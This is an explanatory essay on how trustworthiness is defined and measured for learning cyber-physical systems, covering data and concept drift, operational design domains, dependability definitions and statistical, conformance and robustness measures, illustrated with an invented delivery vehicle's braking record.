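# What trustworthiness means for AI and cyber-physical systems that learn and drift

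## Trust, trustworthiness and three ways a system can change

Trustworthiness is the quality that makes something deserve trust. Engineers apply the word to aircraft controls, medical devices, power grids and, increasingly, software that has learned its task from data, but they do not agree on what it means. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues gathered 128 works on the subject and found schemes with anywhere from five to more than forty characteristics, and no unified view. This disagreement matters much more for a system whose behaviour changes after it has been approved than for a kettle, which behaves about the same from year to year.

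### Cyber-physical systems and learned components

A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and act on physical things, such as a car with automatic braking or an insulin pump. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), adds that the functions are time-sensitive, and that the system must contain a flow of decisions together with information coming in from the physical world, action going out to it, or both. Usually both are present and form a loop: sensors measure, software computes, actuators act, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. When a car brakes, for example, its radar reading is different a tenth of a second later. An answer that arrives too late therefore counts as an error, even if the calculation was correct.

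A hypothetical delivery vehicle must brake when a pedestrian steps into its path. An engineer can write part of its software as rules, such as applying full braking when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. Anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do. Rules for recognising a pedestrian are much harder to write, because they would have to cover a child in a raincoat, a man bent over a pram and a woman half hidden by a van. So developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts a component's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. A component whose behaviour comes from fitting to data in this way is called a learned component.

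Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the training data as, in effect, an encoding of the requirements. If the training images contain almost no wheelchairs, the component may never learn to recognise a wheelchair user, even if the written specification requires it.

Developers can train a learned component once and then freeze it, after which it is as fixed as a hand-written rule. Continual learning, in which training continues after the system enters use, is a separate design choice. Learning also does not make a system autonomous. Máté and colleagues point out that a rule-based autopilot acts on its own without any AI, while a recommendation engine uses AI but is not autonomous.

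### Trust and trustworthiness

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as a user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a scenario that carries some risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which can have or lack it without anyone noticing.

People can easily trust a system more or less than it deserves. Suppose that the delivery vehicle's braking function meets its requirement, but one driver has twice felt it brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, and he switches it off. The function deserved more trust than he gave it. Liebherr and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms reduced trust in a system more than missed detections did, which suggests that his reaction is common. Now suppose that a knock in the depot has tilted the camera on another vehicle in the fleet.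 For months, its driver has watched the function stop for pedestrians, and she has begun to glance at her delivery list in traffic. She trusts the function as much as ever, although it no longer deserves that trust. According to Máté and colleagues, how closely trust follows trustworthiness depends on whether people can judge what the system can do, which is hard when the system is complex and opaque.

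Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust can lead to injury, while too little means that a useful system goes unused or that people redo its work by hand.

Liebherr and colleagues also define trustworthiness. A system is trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy outright when it does so in every scenario for which its makers designed it. This is strict, since a system that fails in one of those scenarios is not trustworthy outright. The definition also conflicts with their account of calibration, in which trust should match the "actual level" of trustworthiness, because a yes-or-no property has no levels. And they concede that data-driven systems typically come with little specification, so in many cases nobody has written down the requirements on which the definition depends.

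### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. The term comes from driving automation. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, uses the engineering society SAE's definition, which includes weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles* specification gives manufacturers a hierarchical taxonomy for describing these conditions. It applies mainly to vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves within limits; a level 5 vehicle could operate everywhere, so its domain is unlimited. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the idea to farm machines, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a counterpart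 for ships, the "operational envelope", which also includes what the human operators can do.

Safety claims hold only inside the domain. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must therefore operate safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by moving to a minimum-risk condition. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, they should consider restricting the domain further. A manufacturer can thus make a failing safety claim hold by narrowing the domain, without changing the vehicle.

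A learned component can fail even on inputs inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may not have learned that sign because so few training images show it. The detector may also miss a European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, even though those settings made it worse at recognising that particular sign. In all three cases the driver sees the vehicle ignore a sign, but the makers undertook to handle only the European ones.

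### Where a change starts and what it alters

A system's behaviour can change because the system itself changes, the world around it changes, or somebody moves it to a new setting.

Changes to the system include retraining, software updates, continual learning and wear. Liebherr and colleagues list repairs and ageing sensors among the reasons trustworthiness varies over a system's life. Several authors in the survey by Máté and colleagues conclude that engineers must keep verifying a learning system for as long as it runs, whereas one certification could be enough for a classical system.

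For changes in the world, a little probability helps. Let x be an input to the learned component, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for it, such as "brake" or "carry on". The joint probability p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of input and correct answer occurs, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct given that input. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, uses this split to separate two kinds of drift.

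Data drift changes p(x). Shorter days and heavier coats change the mix of images that reach the delivery vehicle's software, but the correct response to any given image stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a business that uses socio-economic data to make predictions about its customers while the mix of customers slowly changes.

Concept drift changes p(y|x). If a new law gives priority to anyone waiting at the kerb beside a crossing, the correct response to an image of someone waiting there changes from "carry on" to "brake", even if such images are as common as before.

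The split also shows how a frozen component can get worse. Its overall failure rate is a weighted sum over all inputs:

failure rate = Σ p(x) · P(output is wrong | x)

Data drift changes how often each kind of input occurs. The component can perform as well as before on every image and still fail more often, because the images it handles badly have become more common. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the relation between input and answer may stay the same while different parts of the input range gain or lose importance. Concept drift changes which outputs count as wrong without changing how often each kind of input occurs, and retraining changes the outputs themselves.

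Developers can often spot data drift by watching the inputs. Concept drift is harder to detect because someone usually has to supply correct answers for comparison. Both *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) note that the two often occur together in practice.

Context change happens when the same system is used in a different place, by different people or for a different task. Hodge and colleagues give an example of each. An owner imports a car designed for American roads into Britain, where the other vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ. A hospital robot that used to deal with staff starts dealing with patients. A hospital cleaning robot starts delivering medicines and receives different inputs, even though it works in the same corridors. NIST treats such repurposing as a normal feature of cyber-physical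 systems and gives the example of a mobile phone in a car that also serves as a traffic sensor. A context change can alter p(x), p(y|x) or both.

Where a change starts and which factor it alters are therefore separate questions. A worn camera is a change in the vehicle, but it affects the learned component by sending it different images, so Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and vibrating mounts among the causes of a shift in p(x). They also list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is debatable because the mix-up also changes the correct response to the same input, and such a change is concept drift. A reading of 30 that used to mean frost would now mean a hot day.

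*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) reports that practitioners disagree on how to define the types of drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* follows a growing number of publications in using "concept drift" for any change in the joint probability, which includes data drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) separates the two but calls them "virtual drift" and "real concept drift". The narrower usage, with "data drift" for changes in p(x) and "concept drift" for changes in p(y|x), is clearer because each term refers to one factor of the joint probability.

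*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) raises a more awkward difficulty because it reserves "concept drift" for changes that nobody could foresee. It treats the regular return of hot summers and cool winters as "just part of the concept". On this view, a vehicle that performs worse in autumn has met a change its makers could have predicted.

### The braking example

The invented delivery vehicle must brake in at least 99% of encounters with a pedestrian who steps into its path. It met this requirement in summer, when it braked in 992 of 1,000 encounters. In autumn it braked in 978 of 1,000 and failed the requirement, although nobody had changed the software.

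Going by the percentages, the vehicle was trustworthy in summer but is not now. Yet its software has not changed, so one could also argue that it was never trustworthy and passed in summer only because the streets were easier then. Someone else might reply that the makers never included autumn evenings in the operational design domain, so the vehicle is as trustworthy as it ever was and the mistake lies with whoever sent it out in those conditions.

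Some of this is a matter of fact. A statistical test can show whether chance alone could plausibly produce a gap this large, and a breakdown of the encounters by light and weather can show in which conditions the misses occurred. The makers' documents should settle what the domain includes. People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether the system is trustworthy, because they mean different things by the word.

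"Trustworthiness" has four meanings in use. Many engineers call a system trustworthy when it dependably does what people intended it to do. Others define trustworthiness by a list of characteristics, which in NIST's 2017 framework are security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, as quoted by Máté and colleagues, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Writers who start from trust between people hold that a trustworthy system must deserve trust in a fuller sense, which in a person requires goodwill and integrity as well as ability.

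## Trustworthiness as doing what was intended

Many engineers judge a braking function much as they would judge a pump. It deserves trust if it keeps doing what it was intended to do, even under difficult conditions. Several similar wordings of this idea have appeared since the late 1990s, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the delivery vehicle is trustworthy.

### From networks to dependable computing

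*Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a report by a US National Research Council committee, examined large networked computer systems such as the telephone network and the internet. It called such a system trustworthy if it does what people require and expect of it, and nothing else, despite disruptions in its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and attacks. It also required designers to avoid, remove or tolerate their own errors.

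The phrase "not other things" rules out unwanted behaviour that a requirement doesn't mention. The delivery vehicle's requirement covers only encounters with pedestrians, so a vehicle that braked hard every fifty metres could meet it. That vehicle would not be trustworthy by the committee's definition, because nobody requires or expects a delivery vehicle to brake like that.

Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr defined more exact terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A system's function is what people intend it to do. Its service is its behaviour as users perceive it, and is correct when it carries out the function. A failure is an event in which the service deviates from correct service. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust.

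The paper also describes how failures come about. A fault, such as mud on the camera, causes an error, which is a wrong internal state, such as a list of nearby objects that omits a pedestrian. The error becomes a failure only when it affects the service, as when the pedestrian steps out and the vehicle drives on. Mud can sit on the lens through a week of empty roads without causing a failure, which gives engineers time to prevent one by cleaning the lens or checking the camera against the radar. Hostile acts also count as faults, so blinding the camera with a laser starts the same sequence.

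On this account, a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification may describe the intended function badly. If the makers of a vehicle forgot to mention wheelchair users in its specification and the vehicle does not brake for one, it has still failed.

Every real system fails sometimes, so Avizienis and his co-authors add a second definition to test whether a system is dependable. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The vehicle's 99% requirement limits how often it misses but not how severe the misses are, so a miss at walking pace counts the same as a miss at 50 km/h. Avizienis and his co-authors also conclude that dependability and trustworthiness as the 1999 committee defined it have essentially the same goals.

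### The "demonstrable likelihood" in the NIST framework

The second volume of NIST's 2017 framework contains the reports of its working groups, and the report of the sub-group on cybersecurity and privacy opens by defining trustworthiness as "the demonstrable likelihood that the system performs according to designed behavior". Writers often credit this definition to the framework itself, but the first volume's table of aspects describes trustworthiness only as concerns about the five characteristics named earlier, and the glossary has no entry for the word. Both volumes carry a notice that they record outside perspectives and do not represent official NIST positions, so this is a working group's definition, and "NIST defines" overstates its standing.

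It differs from the older definitions in two ways. First, "designed behavior" makes the designers' intention the standard, whereas the 1999 committee used what people require and expect. Second, it treats trustworthiness as a likelihood, which comes in degrees, so one vehicle can be more trustworthy than another even if both pass.

The sentence continues "under any set of conditions", which can be read two ways. If "any" means "every", a vehicle built for city streets is rated lower if it performs poorly in a sandstorm. If it means "whichever set is specified", the vehicle has a separate likelihood for each set, such as summer streets or autumn streets. The second reading is more sensible and better fits the first volume, where reliability means stable performance in expected conditions. Resilience covers unexpected conditions and allows the system to return to a reduced level of performance.

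NIST's online glossary also includes two definitions from SP 800-160, a publication on security engineering. In the first, trustworthiness is the degree to which a component's behaviour demonstrably complies with its stated requirements. In the second, a system is trustworthy if it deserves to be trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements "may be needed". The vehicle that ignores a wheelchair user could meet its stated requirements without meeting the needed ones.

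### A verdict for each scenario

Liebherr and colleagues wanted the definition introduced earlier, with its separate verdict for each scenario, to be one that engineers could formalise and use as a basis for measurement. With s for the system, u for the user, r for the scenario and reqs(u, r) for what that user requires in that scenario, it becomes:

s is trustworthy for u in r ⇔ s satisfies reqs(u, r)

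s is trustworthy for u ⇔ s satisfies reqs(u, r) for every r in the operational design domain

The words "for u" in the second line are an addition. The published version omits the user at that point and treats trustworthiness as objective and as something that generalises to a group or a whole society. This works when everyone wants the same thing from the system. But a driver who is running late may want no needless stops, while a pedestrian, who is not a user, wants the vehicle to brake at the slightest doubt.

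Judging every scenario separately can give a different result from judging the average. Suppose that the vehicle's encounters divide by light as follows:

| | Daylight | Dusk | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 946 of 950 (99.6%) | 46 of 50 (92.0%) | 992 of 1,000 (99.2%) |
| Autumn | 762 of 765 (99.6%) | 216 of 235 (91.9%) | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) |

The vehicle performs almost identically in both seasons, but in autumn it meets far more people at dusk. If the 99% requirement applies to the average, the vehicle counted as trustworthy in summer but no longer does. If the requirement applies to each scenario, the vehicle counts as untrustworthy in both seasons because it fails at dusk. If the makers excluded dusk from the operational design domain, it passes in both.

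The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. "Dusk" is a broad scenario, while "a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk in the rain" is a narrow one that may occur once a year, too rarely for a percentage to mean much. If each encounter counts as its own scenario, a single miss makes the system untrustworthy, and no pedestrian detector would pass. Liebherr and colleagues set no rule for dividing scenarios, so whoever draws up the list strongly influences the result.

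### Ability and assessability

Máté and colleagues looked for what the existing definitions have in common. They reviewed 128 works in a rapid literature review, a method that gives up some of the rigour of a systematic review to save time. They found 112 of the works by searching databases by hand and following citations, and the other 16 by screening another 343 records with the help of a language model.

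From this literature they drew two "pillars". *Ability* is the technical capacity to perform correctly and reliably, which they divide into validity (performing as intended and meeting requirements), reliability, safety, security and resilience. *Assessability* means that the people concerned can evaluate or verify the system's behaviour, or have justified confidence in it. It consists of transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability.

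They sorted 20 works under the two pillars, and 17 had entries under both. They present this as an interpretation that others can inspect, not as proof of agreement. The 2004 paper on dependability appears under both pillars because it calls for justified trust in the service and describes ways of justifying it. The NIST framework has no entry under assessability. That is fair to the definition in the first volume, which they cite, but the word "demonstrable" in the second volume would fill the gap.

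Neither pillar addresses whether the intended behaviour is good, which needs separate treatment. Máté and colleagues treat privacy and fairness as requirements that a particular application may have. If an application has a privacy requirement, a breach of privacy is a failure to do what was intended.

Their model fits awkwardly with the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. They accept that a system can be technically trustworthy even if its users cannot assess it, yet such a system lacks one of the model's two pillars. Their worked example, a robot vacuum cleaner, raises a similar difficulty. They remove safety, security and accountability from the version for users because, they say, these matter little to users' trust, although certification agencies need them. But a battery can catch fire even if the owner has never considered the risk. They also want the people involved to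 check that the trustworthiness scores correlate with perceived trust, but a high correlation would count against the scores where that trust is misplaced.

### Where the definitions part

| Definition | Whose intention counts | Verdict | Coverage | Faults and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council (1999) | People who require and expect something of the system | Yes or no | Not specified | Included |
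| Avizienis and co-authors (2004) | Whoever intends the function, even if the specification gets it wrong | A limit on frequency and severity | Failures overall | Included |
| NIST working group (2017) | Designers | Degree | "Any set of conditions" | Included through security and resilience |
| Liebherr and colleagues | Users | Yes or no | Every scenario in the domain | Only if the scenarios or requirements mention them |
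| Máté and colleagues | Stakeholders, depending on the application | Levels for each characteristic | Mostly overall rates | Included, unless tailoring removes them |

Even people working from the same framework can disagree about whether trustworthiness comes in degrees. Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped to lead the work on the NIST framework, turned it into formal logic in *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They arrange concerns in a tree with trustworthiness at the top, and a concern is satisfied only if everything beneath it is. One of their examples is automated emergency braking, which should detect an obstacle and stop the vehicle safely. Suppose the vehicle brakes perfectly in every test, but the messages between its components lack the encryption its designers specified. Confidentiality then fails, and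 with it cybersecurity, security and trustworthiness. The method doesn't measure partial trustworthiness, although Balduccini and colleagues note that others could extend it to numerical scores.

This strictness is useful when a single weakness, such as a security hole, can undo everything else. It is less useful for comparing two vehicles that both fall short, or for deciding whether an update has improved one of them. For such comparisons, Máté and colleagues propose ladders of levels. In their vacuum-cleaner example, a system reaches the top level if its validity is above 98% and the next level down if it is above 95%. On that ladder, the delivery vehicle would have dropped one level between summer and autumn.

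Definitions by degree can also leave unclear which of two probabilities they mean. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, mention a usage in which trustworthiness is the probability that a system has some established property. The working group's likelihood is the probability that the system performs as designed. In summer the vehicle braked in 99.2% of encounters, which estimates the probability that it will brake next time. If every possible braking rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, 992 successes in 1,000 encounters give only about a 67% probability that the vehicle has the property "brakes at least 99% of the time". More testing could raise the 67% towards certainty without any change to the vehicle.

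Because the definitions treat faults differently, they can lead to different judgements of the vehicle whose camera was tilted by a knock in the depot. Suppose it met all its requirements until then. By the definition of Liebherr and colleagues, it was trustworthy before the knock but not afterwards. The 1999 committee's definition supports a harsher judgement. Under it, a trustworthy system does what people require *despite* disruptions, and one ordinary bump disabled this one for months without anyone noticing. One could reasonably conclude that the vehicle was never trustworthy and had met its requirements only by luck.

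The two definitions differ in the same way on attacks. If the requirements cover only ordinary traffic, no scenario in the domain includes a prankster with a laser pointer, so he does not affect the scenario-based verdict. He does count under the 1999 definition, which includes attacks from the start.

### Why engineers favour this approach

The best argument for these definitions is that evidence can show whether a system meets them. A manufacturer, a regulator and an injured pedestrian's lawyer can all read the same log and see whether the vehicle braked. If it did not, engineers can look for the error that led to the failure, and then for the fault that caused the error. Liebherr and colleagues add that providers and users could write such requirements into formal contracts.

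Methods for checking that software functions correctly also exist already. Chance and colleagues describe them as relatively mature, with several decades of use, but see a need for sound methods and metrics for qualities such as fairness and beneficence. Defining trustworthiness as doing what was intended also means nobody has to settle whether a machine can mean well. Máté and colleagues leave benevolence and integrity out of their pillars because a system cannot intend good or be honest as a person can.

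The better versions of the "doing what was intended" definition cover attacks, operators' mistakes and unwanted behaviour, and can include privacy or fairness if someone specifies them as requirements. They therefore largely avoid the common complaint that the definition reduces trustworthiness to reliability. A more serious complaint is that a system may do something bad exactly as intended. Engineering a system to meet the definition more closely can't solve this problem, because the definition doesn't test whether the intention was good.

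### Dependability and systems that learn

Máté and colleagues write that the equivalence between trustworthiness and dependability "weakens for learning systems". They do not argue for the claim there, but other parts of their paper suggest that the equivalence weakens because learning systems need continued verification and their learned components are opaque.

Chance and colleagues point out that most conventional processes assume engineers can define the requirements completely and precisely before the system goes into operation, and then treat them as fixed. Most existing standards likewise move from requirements through design, implementation and testing to deployment. A system that adapts through experience does not fit this sequence, because part of its design happens after testing.

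This matters because the 2004 definition includes the word "justifiably." As Máté and colleagues summarize it, the justification comes from removing faults and forecasting those that remain. Both are harder with a learned component. If a programmer has typed the wrong stopping distance, a colleague can find the line and correct it. But if a detector misses wheelchair users, the cause lies in the training images and a great many fitted numbers, and retraining the detector on more wheelchairs may make it worse at something else. Engineers forecasting faults also have to assume that the future system will resemble the one they tested. If a vehicle kept learning after August, its 992 summer successes would be evidence about an earlier version of the system.

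Defenders of the older view can reply that dependability always meant service that users can *justifiably* trust, so a system stops being dependable when that justification lapses. On this view, learning makes dependability harder to establish but does not separate it from trustworthiness. This seems right as a point about the 2004 wording, and Máté and colleagues themselves base their ability pillar on classical dependability. But for systems that learn, it is no longer enough to establish dependability once, before deployment, and rely on the result for the life of the product.

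Chance and colleagues report that some authors consider proof at design time unachievable for complex, highly automated systems and want to verify them during operation instead. They add that designing a suitable "oracle", a source of correct answers against which to judge the system, remains an unsolved problem. For example, if the delivery vehicle's own sensors supply the record of encounters, a pedestrian the vehicle never detects does not appear in the log as a miss.

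## How agreement between intended and actual behaviour is measured

Given a statement of what a system should do and a record of what it did, engineers still have to measure how closely the two agree. For the delivery vehicle, they could count how often it braked, compare its motion with that of a reference model, or keep a running score of that agreement while it drives. These methods need different information, and the same vehicle can do well on one and badly on another.

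### Comparing probabilities

When a requirement is a percentage, the obvious comparison is between an intended probability and an observed frequency. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, built a formal logic around it. The system under test can be a black box, but someone has to state openly the intended probability *a* of a given output. Testers then run the system *n* times and record the frequency *f* with which the output occurs. The system counts as trustworthy for that output if

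|a − f| ≤ ε(n)

and as untrustworthy if the gap is larger. The threshold ε(n) depends on the application and the number of trials. One option is to take it from a 95% confidence interval, a range around the observed frequency calculated by a method that captures the true probability in about 95% of samples.

D'Asaro and colleagues use an unfamiliar die to show how sample size affects the assessment. A fair die lands on five one time in six, or about 17% of the time. The unfamiliar die lands on five in 5 of 10 throws, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 81%. The interval excludes 17%, so the die counts as untrustworthy. Twenty more throws bring the total to 8 fives in 30 and the interval to 12% to 46%, which includes 17%, so the die now counts as trustworthy.

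The delivery vehicle was meant to brake in 99% of encounters, and in autumn it braked in 978 of 1,000. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 99% would brake 990 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about 3.1. The shortfall of 12 is about 3.8 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a thousand such autumns. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 96.9% to 98.7% for its true braking rate. This excludes 99%, so the vehicle is untrustworthy under the rule.

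If the testers had recorded only 100 encounters and the vehicle had braked in 98, the normal approximation would work badly, because its interval would extend past 100%. The Wilson interval avoids that problem and runs from about 93.0% to 99.4%. It includes 99%, so the vehicle passes, although it braked at almost the same rate as before. But the interval also includes 94%, so passing means only that the tests have not ruled out the intended rate. A manufacturer who tests less will find it easier to pass.

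A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above 99%. The vehicle would then have failed even in summer, because the Wilson interval for 992 of 1,000 starts at 98.4%. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which gave only a 67% probability, based on the summer record, that the vehicle met its requirement. The choice between the two rules determines whether the manufacturer or pedestrians should bear the risk when there is too little evidence.

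The published rule also penalises a system for doing better than intended. If the vehicle braked in all 1,000 encounters, the interval would run from 99.6% to 100% and exclude the intended 99%, so the vehicle would be classed as untrustworthy. Checking for deviations in both directions is sensible for a die, where too many fives are as suspicious as too few. For a minimum requirement, only a shortfall should count, so the test should be a − f ≤ ε(n).

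Much of this is ordinary statistics, but the logic adds rules for combining probabilities, so a verdict about a whole system comes with a derivation that others can check line by line. For example, if the detector should find 99.5% of pedestrians and the brakes should respond to 99.5% of detections, the intended rate for the whole function is about 99.0%.

The intended probability must not come from the data under test. D'Asaro and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. It is untrustworthy as a fair coin, but if the testers then assume a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, it counts as trustworthy on the same ten tosses. Changing the assumption is fine when the aim is to find a plausible hypothesis about the coin. A manufacturer would be less justified in doing the same by lowering the intended braking rate to 98% after seeing the autumn figures.

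The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and that the vehicle has the same probability of braking in each. If one foggy week caused most of the misses, the encounters in that week were not independent, and 3.8 standard deviations overstates the evidence. Drift violates the second assumption because it changes the probability of braking. The logic's update rule pools old and new trials, which can hide a decline. Suppose the fleet had recorded 4,960 stops in 5,000 summer encounters. Adding the autumn figures would give 5,938 of 6,000, or 98.97%, and the vehicle would pass.

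Analysing subgroups separately can reveal weaknesses that pooled data hide. In the breakdown given earlier, the vehicle braked in 46 of 50 dusk encounters in summer. The Wilson interval for dusk alone runs from about 81% to 97%, so 50 encounters were enough to reveal the weakness months before the overall figure fell. But testers who check many subgroups will also get false alarms, because with 95% intervals about one sound subgroup in twenty will fail by chance.

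All of these calculations need outcomes that someone can label right or wrong. They also count every stop the same, whether the vehicle halted five metres or five centimetres from the pedestrian.

### Comparing signals

Engineers usually develop a cyber-physical system through a series of models, from simple to detailed, before they build it. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a way to check that two versions behave alike. Testers give both versions the same starting conditions and inputs, and then compare their output signals with a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value. The signals *y* and *y′* are close if, for every sample y(t), there is a sample y′(s) such that

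|t − s| < τ and |y(t) − y′(s)| < ε

and the same holds with the signals swapped. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, matching samples must also come after the same number of switches.

Suppose a reference model slows from 14 m/s at a steady 7 m/s², and the real vehicle does the same 0.08 seconds later. During braking, their speeds at the same instant can differ by 0.56 m/s. With tolerances of 0.1 seconds and 0.5 m/s, the signals are still close, because each speed on one curve appears on the other 0.08 seconds earlier or later. If the delay were 0.3 seconds, the best match within the time tolerance would be off by about 1.4 m/s, and the vehicle would fail.

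At 14 m/s, a delay of 0.08 seconds means the vehicle travels another 1.1 metres before it stops. If the testers had compared positions instead of speeds, with a tolerance of half a metre, the vehicle would have failed, because allowing for a shift in time does not remove the difference between two stopping positions. The verdict therefore depends on which signals the testers compare as well as on the tolerances, and they should choose both based on what could happen to the pedestrian.

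Abbas and colleagues give three reasons to compare a finished system with its model as well as testing it against its specification. Too little may be known about how a bought-in component works to verify it formally, parts of a specification may exist only in plain-language test plans, and nobody specifies everything that a complex system does. A vehicle that shudders as it stops could meet every written braking requirement, but comparing it with a reference model that stops smoothly would show the shudder. Conformance testing can therefore catch some of the unwanted behaviour that the 1999 committee excluded with the words "not other things".

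Testers search for an input and a starting condition that make the two outputs disagree. Abbas and colleagues use an optimiser that tries an input, measures how close the outputs came to violating the tolerance, and uses the result to choose the next input. A violation gives engineers a concrete case to debug. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed the bad input, and Abbas and colleagues call their method "best effort". They also show how to look for the smallest tolerances in time and value that the system meets, which measures the degree of agreement instead of giving only a yes or no. There may be several such pairs of tolerances, since a system can need more tolerance in time and less in value, or the reverse.

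The definition matches each sample separately, so a signal can wobble within the time window and still pass. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) points to a stronger measure, the Skorokhod metric, which stretches or compresses time without changing the order of events. The paper also extends conformance to systems that behave randomly, where a single pair of signals provides little evidence.

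Conformance testing needs a reference model that testers have reason to trust. If the model brakes too late, a vehicle that matches it perfectly will too. The delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector poses a harder problem, because no simple model can correctly identify pedestrians from raw camera images. Testing on the street is also difficult, because testers must know exactly what inputs the vehicle received to give the model the same ones.

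### How far a requirement is met or missed

Signal temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about how signals behave over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Let d(t) be the distance in metres between the vehicle and a pedestrian, *t* seconds after the pedestrian steps out. The requirement that the vehicle always stay more than one metre away for the next five seconds is

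□[0,5] (d(t) > 1)

where □ means "always". Its robustness is the smallest margin over those five seconds:

robustness = min (d(t) − 1), for t from 0 to 5

If the required minimum distance is 1 metre, a closest approach of 1.8 metres gives a robustness of +0.8 metres, and a closest approach of 0.6 metres gives −0.4 metres. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) states that a signal meets the requirement if and only if its robustness is positive. Abbas and colleagues treat zero as the borderline, where the smallest change could reverse the verdict. They also use a version of robustness that measures how far a signal would have to shift in time to reverse the verdict.

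Robustness can reveal a decline before any failures occur. Suppose worn brake pads reduced the vehicle's typical margin from 1.5 metres to 0.4 metres over the autumn. The percentage of successful stops might not change, but robustness would fall by more than a metre. Robustness also distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable stop, which the 99% requirement does not. Like that requirement, however, it does not account for the vehicle's speed unless engineers include speed in the formula.

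Requirements measured in different units are hard to combine. Suppose the vehicle must also keep its deceleration below 8 m/s² to protect its cargo, and it meets this limit by 0.3 m/s². The standard rule for "and" takes the smaller margin, so the overall robustness is 0.3, even though 0.3 m/s² can't be compared directly with 0.8 metres. Engineers have to put the margins on a common scale first, and the scale they choose affects which requirement determines the score.

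Engineers can calculate robustness without a reference model, but they need a requirement written in terms of measurable signals, and they need to measure those signals reliably. On a test track, they can fit the dummy pedestrian with a position sensor. In traffic, d(t) usually comes from the vehicle's own detector, so an undetected pedestrian produces neither a negative score nor a logged miss.

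### Scoring agreement during operation

A measure of agreement is more useful if it is available in time to prevent an accident. *A framework for trustworthiness assessment based on fidelity* (De Florio and Primiero, 2018) proposes measuring fidelity, or how closely a system's internal representation follows events outside it, and acting when the two diverge.

One example is the Patriot missile-defence system in the Gulf War. Its software counted time in tenths of a second, and a small conversion error grew the longer the system ran without a reboot. On 25 February 1991 the system failed to launch against an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 US Army reservists and injured 97. The error and the remedy, a regular reboot, were both common knowledge by then, but nobody had established how much drift the system could tolerate.

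De Florio and Primiero score fidelity as the inverse of the drift Δ at time *t*:

fidelity = 1 / Δ(t)

They calculate one score for the user and another for the machine, whose separate drifts they combine with weights chosen for the application. A control loop then monitors the system, analyses the scores, plans a response and carries it out. The response depends on the pair of scores:

| State of the system | User score | Machine score | Response |
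|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | High | High | Continue |
| Unstable | Medium to high | Low | Reconfigure |
| Unsafe | Low | Medium to high | Raise an alarm |
| Untrustworthy | Low | Low | Treat further operation as inadvisable |

In the delivery vehicle, the software could predict the stopping distance each time the driver brakes and compare it with the distance the vehicle takes. On wet leaves, the vehicle might need 12 metres to stop instead of the predicted 10. The machine score would fall, and the software could lower the vehicle's top speed until the gap closed. This method gets a measurement from every ordinary stop at a traffic light, whereas counting failures would require waiting for some to happen.

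The formula is crude. It is undefined when the drift is zero, the ideal case, and it depends on the units. A drift of half a metre gives a score of 2, while the same drift measured in centimetres gives 0.02. De Florio and Primiero leave the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each application. Their prototype tracked processor load, a video player and a user's typing, and it flagged a burst of keystrokes as abnormal. The test shows that the parts can work together, but not that a falling score predicts accidents.

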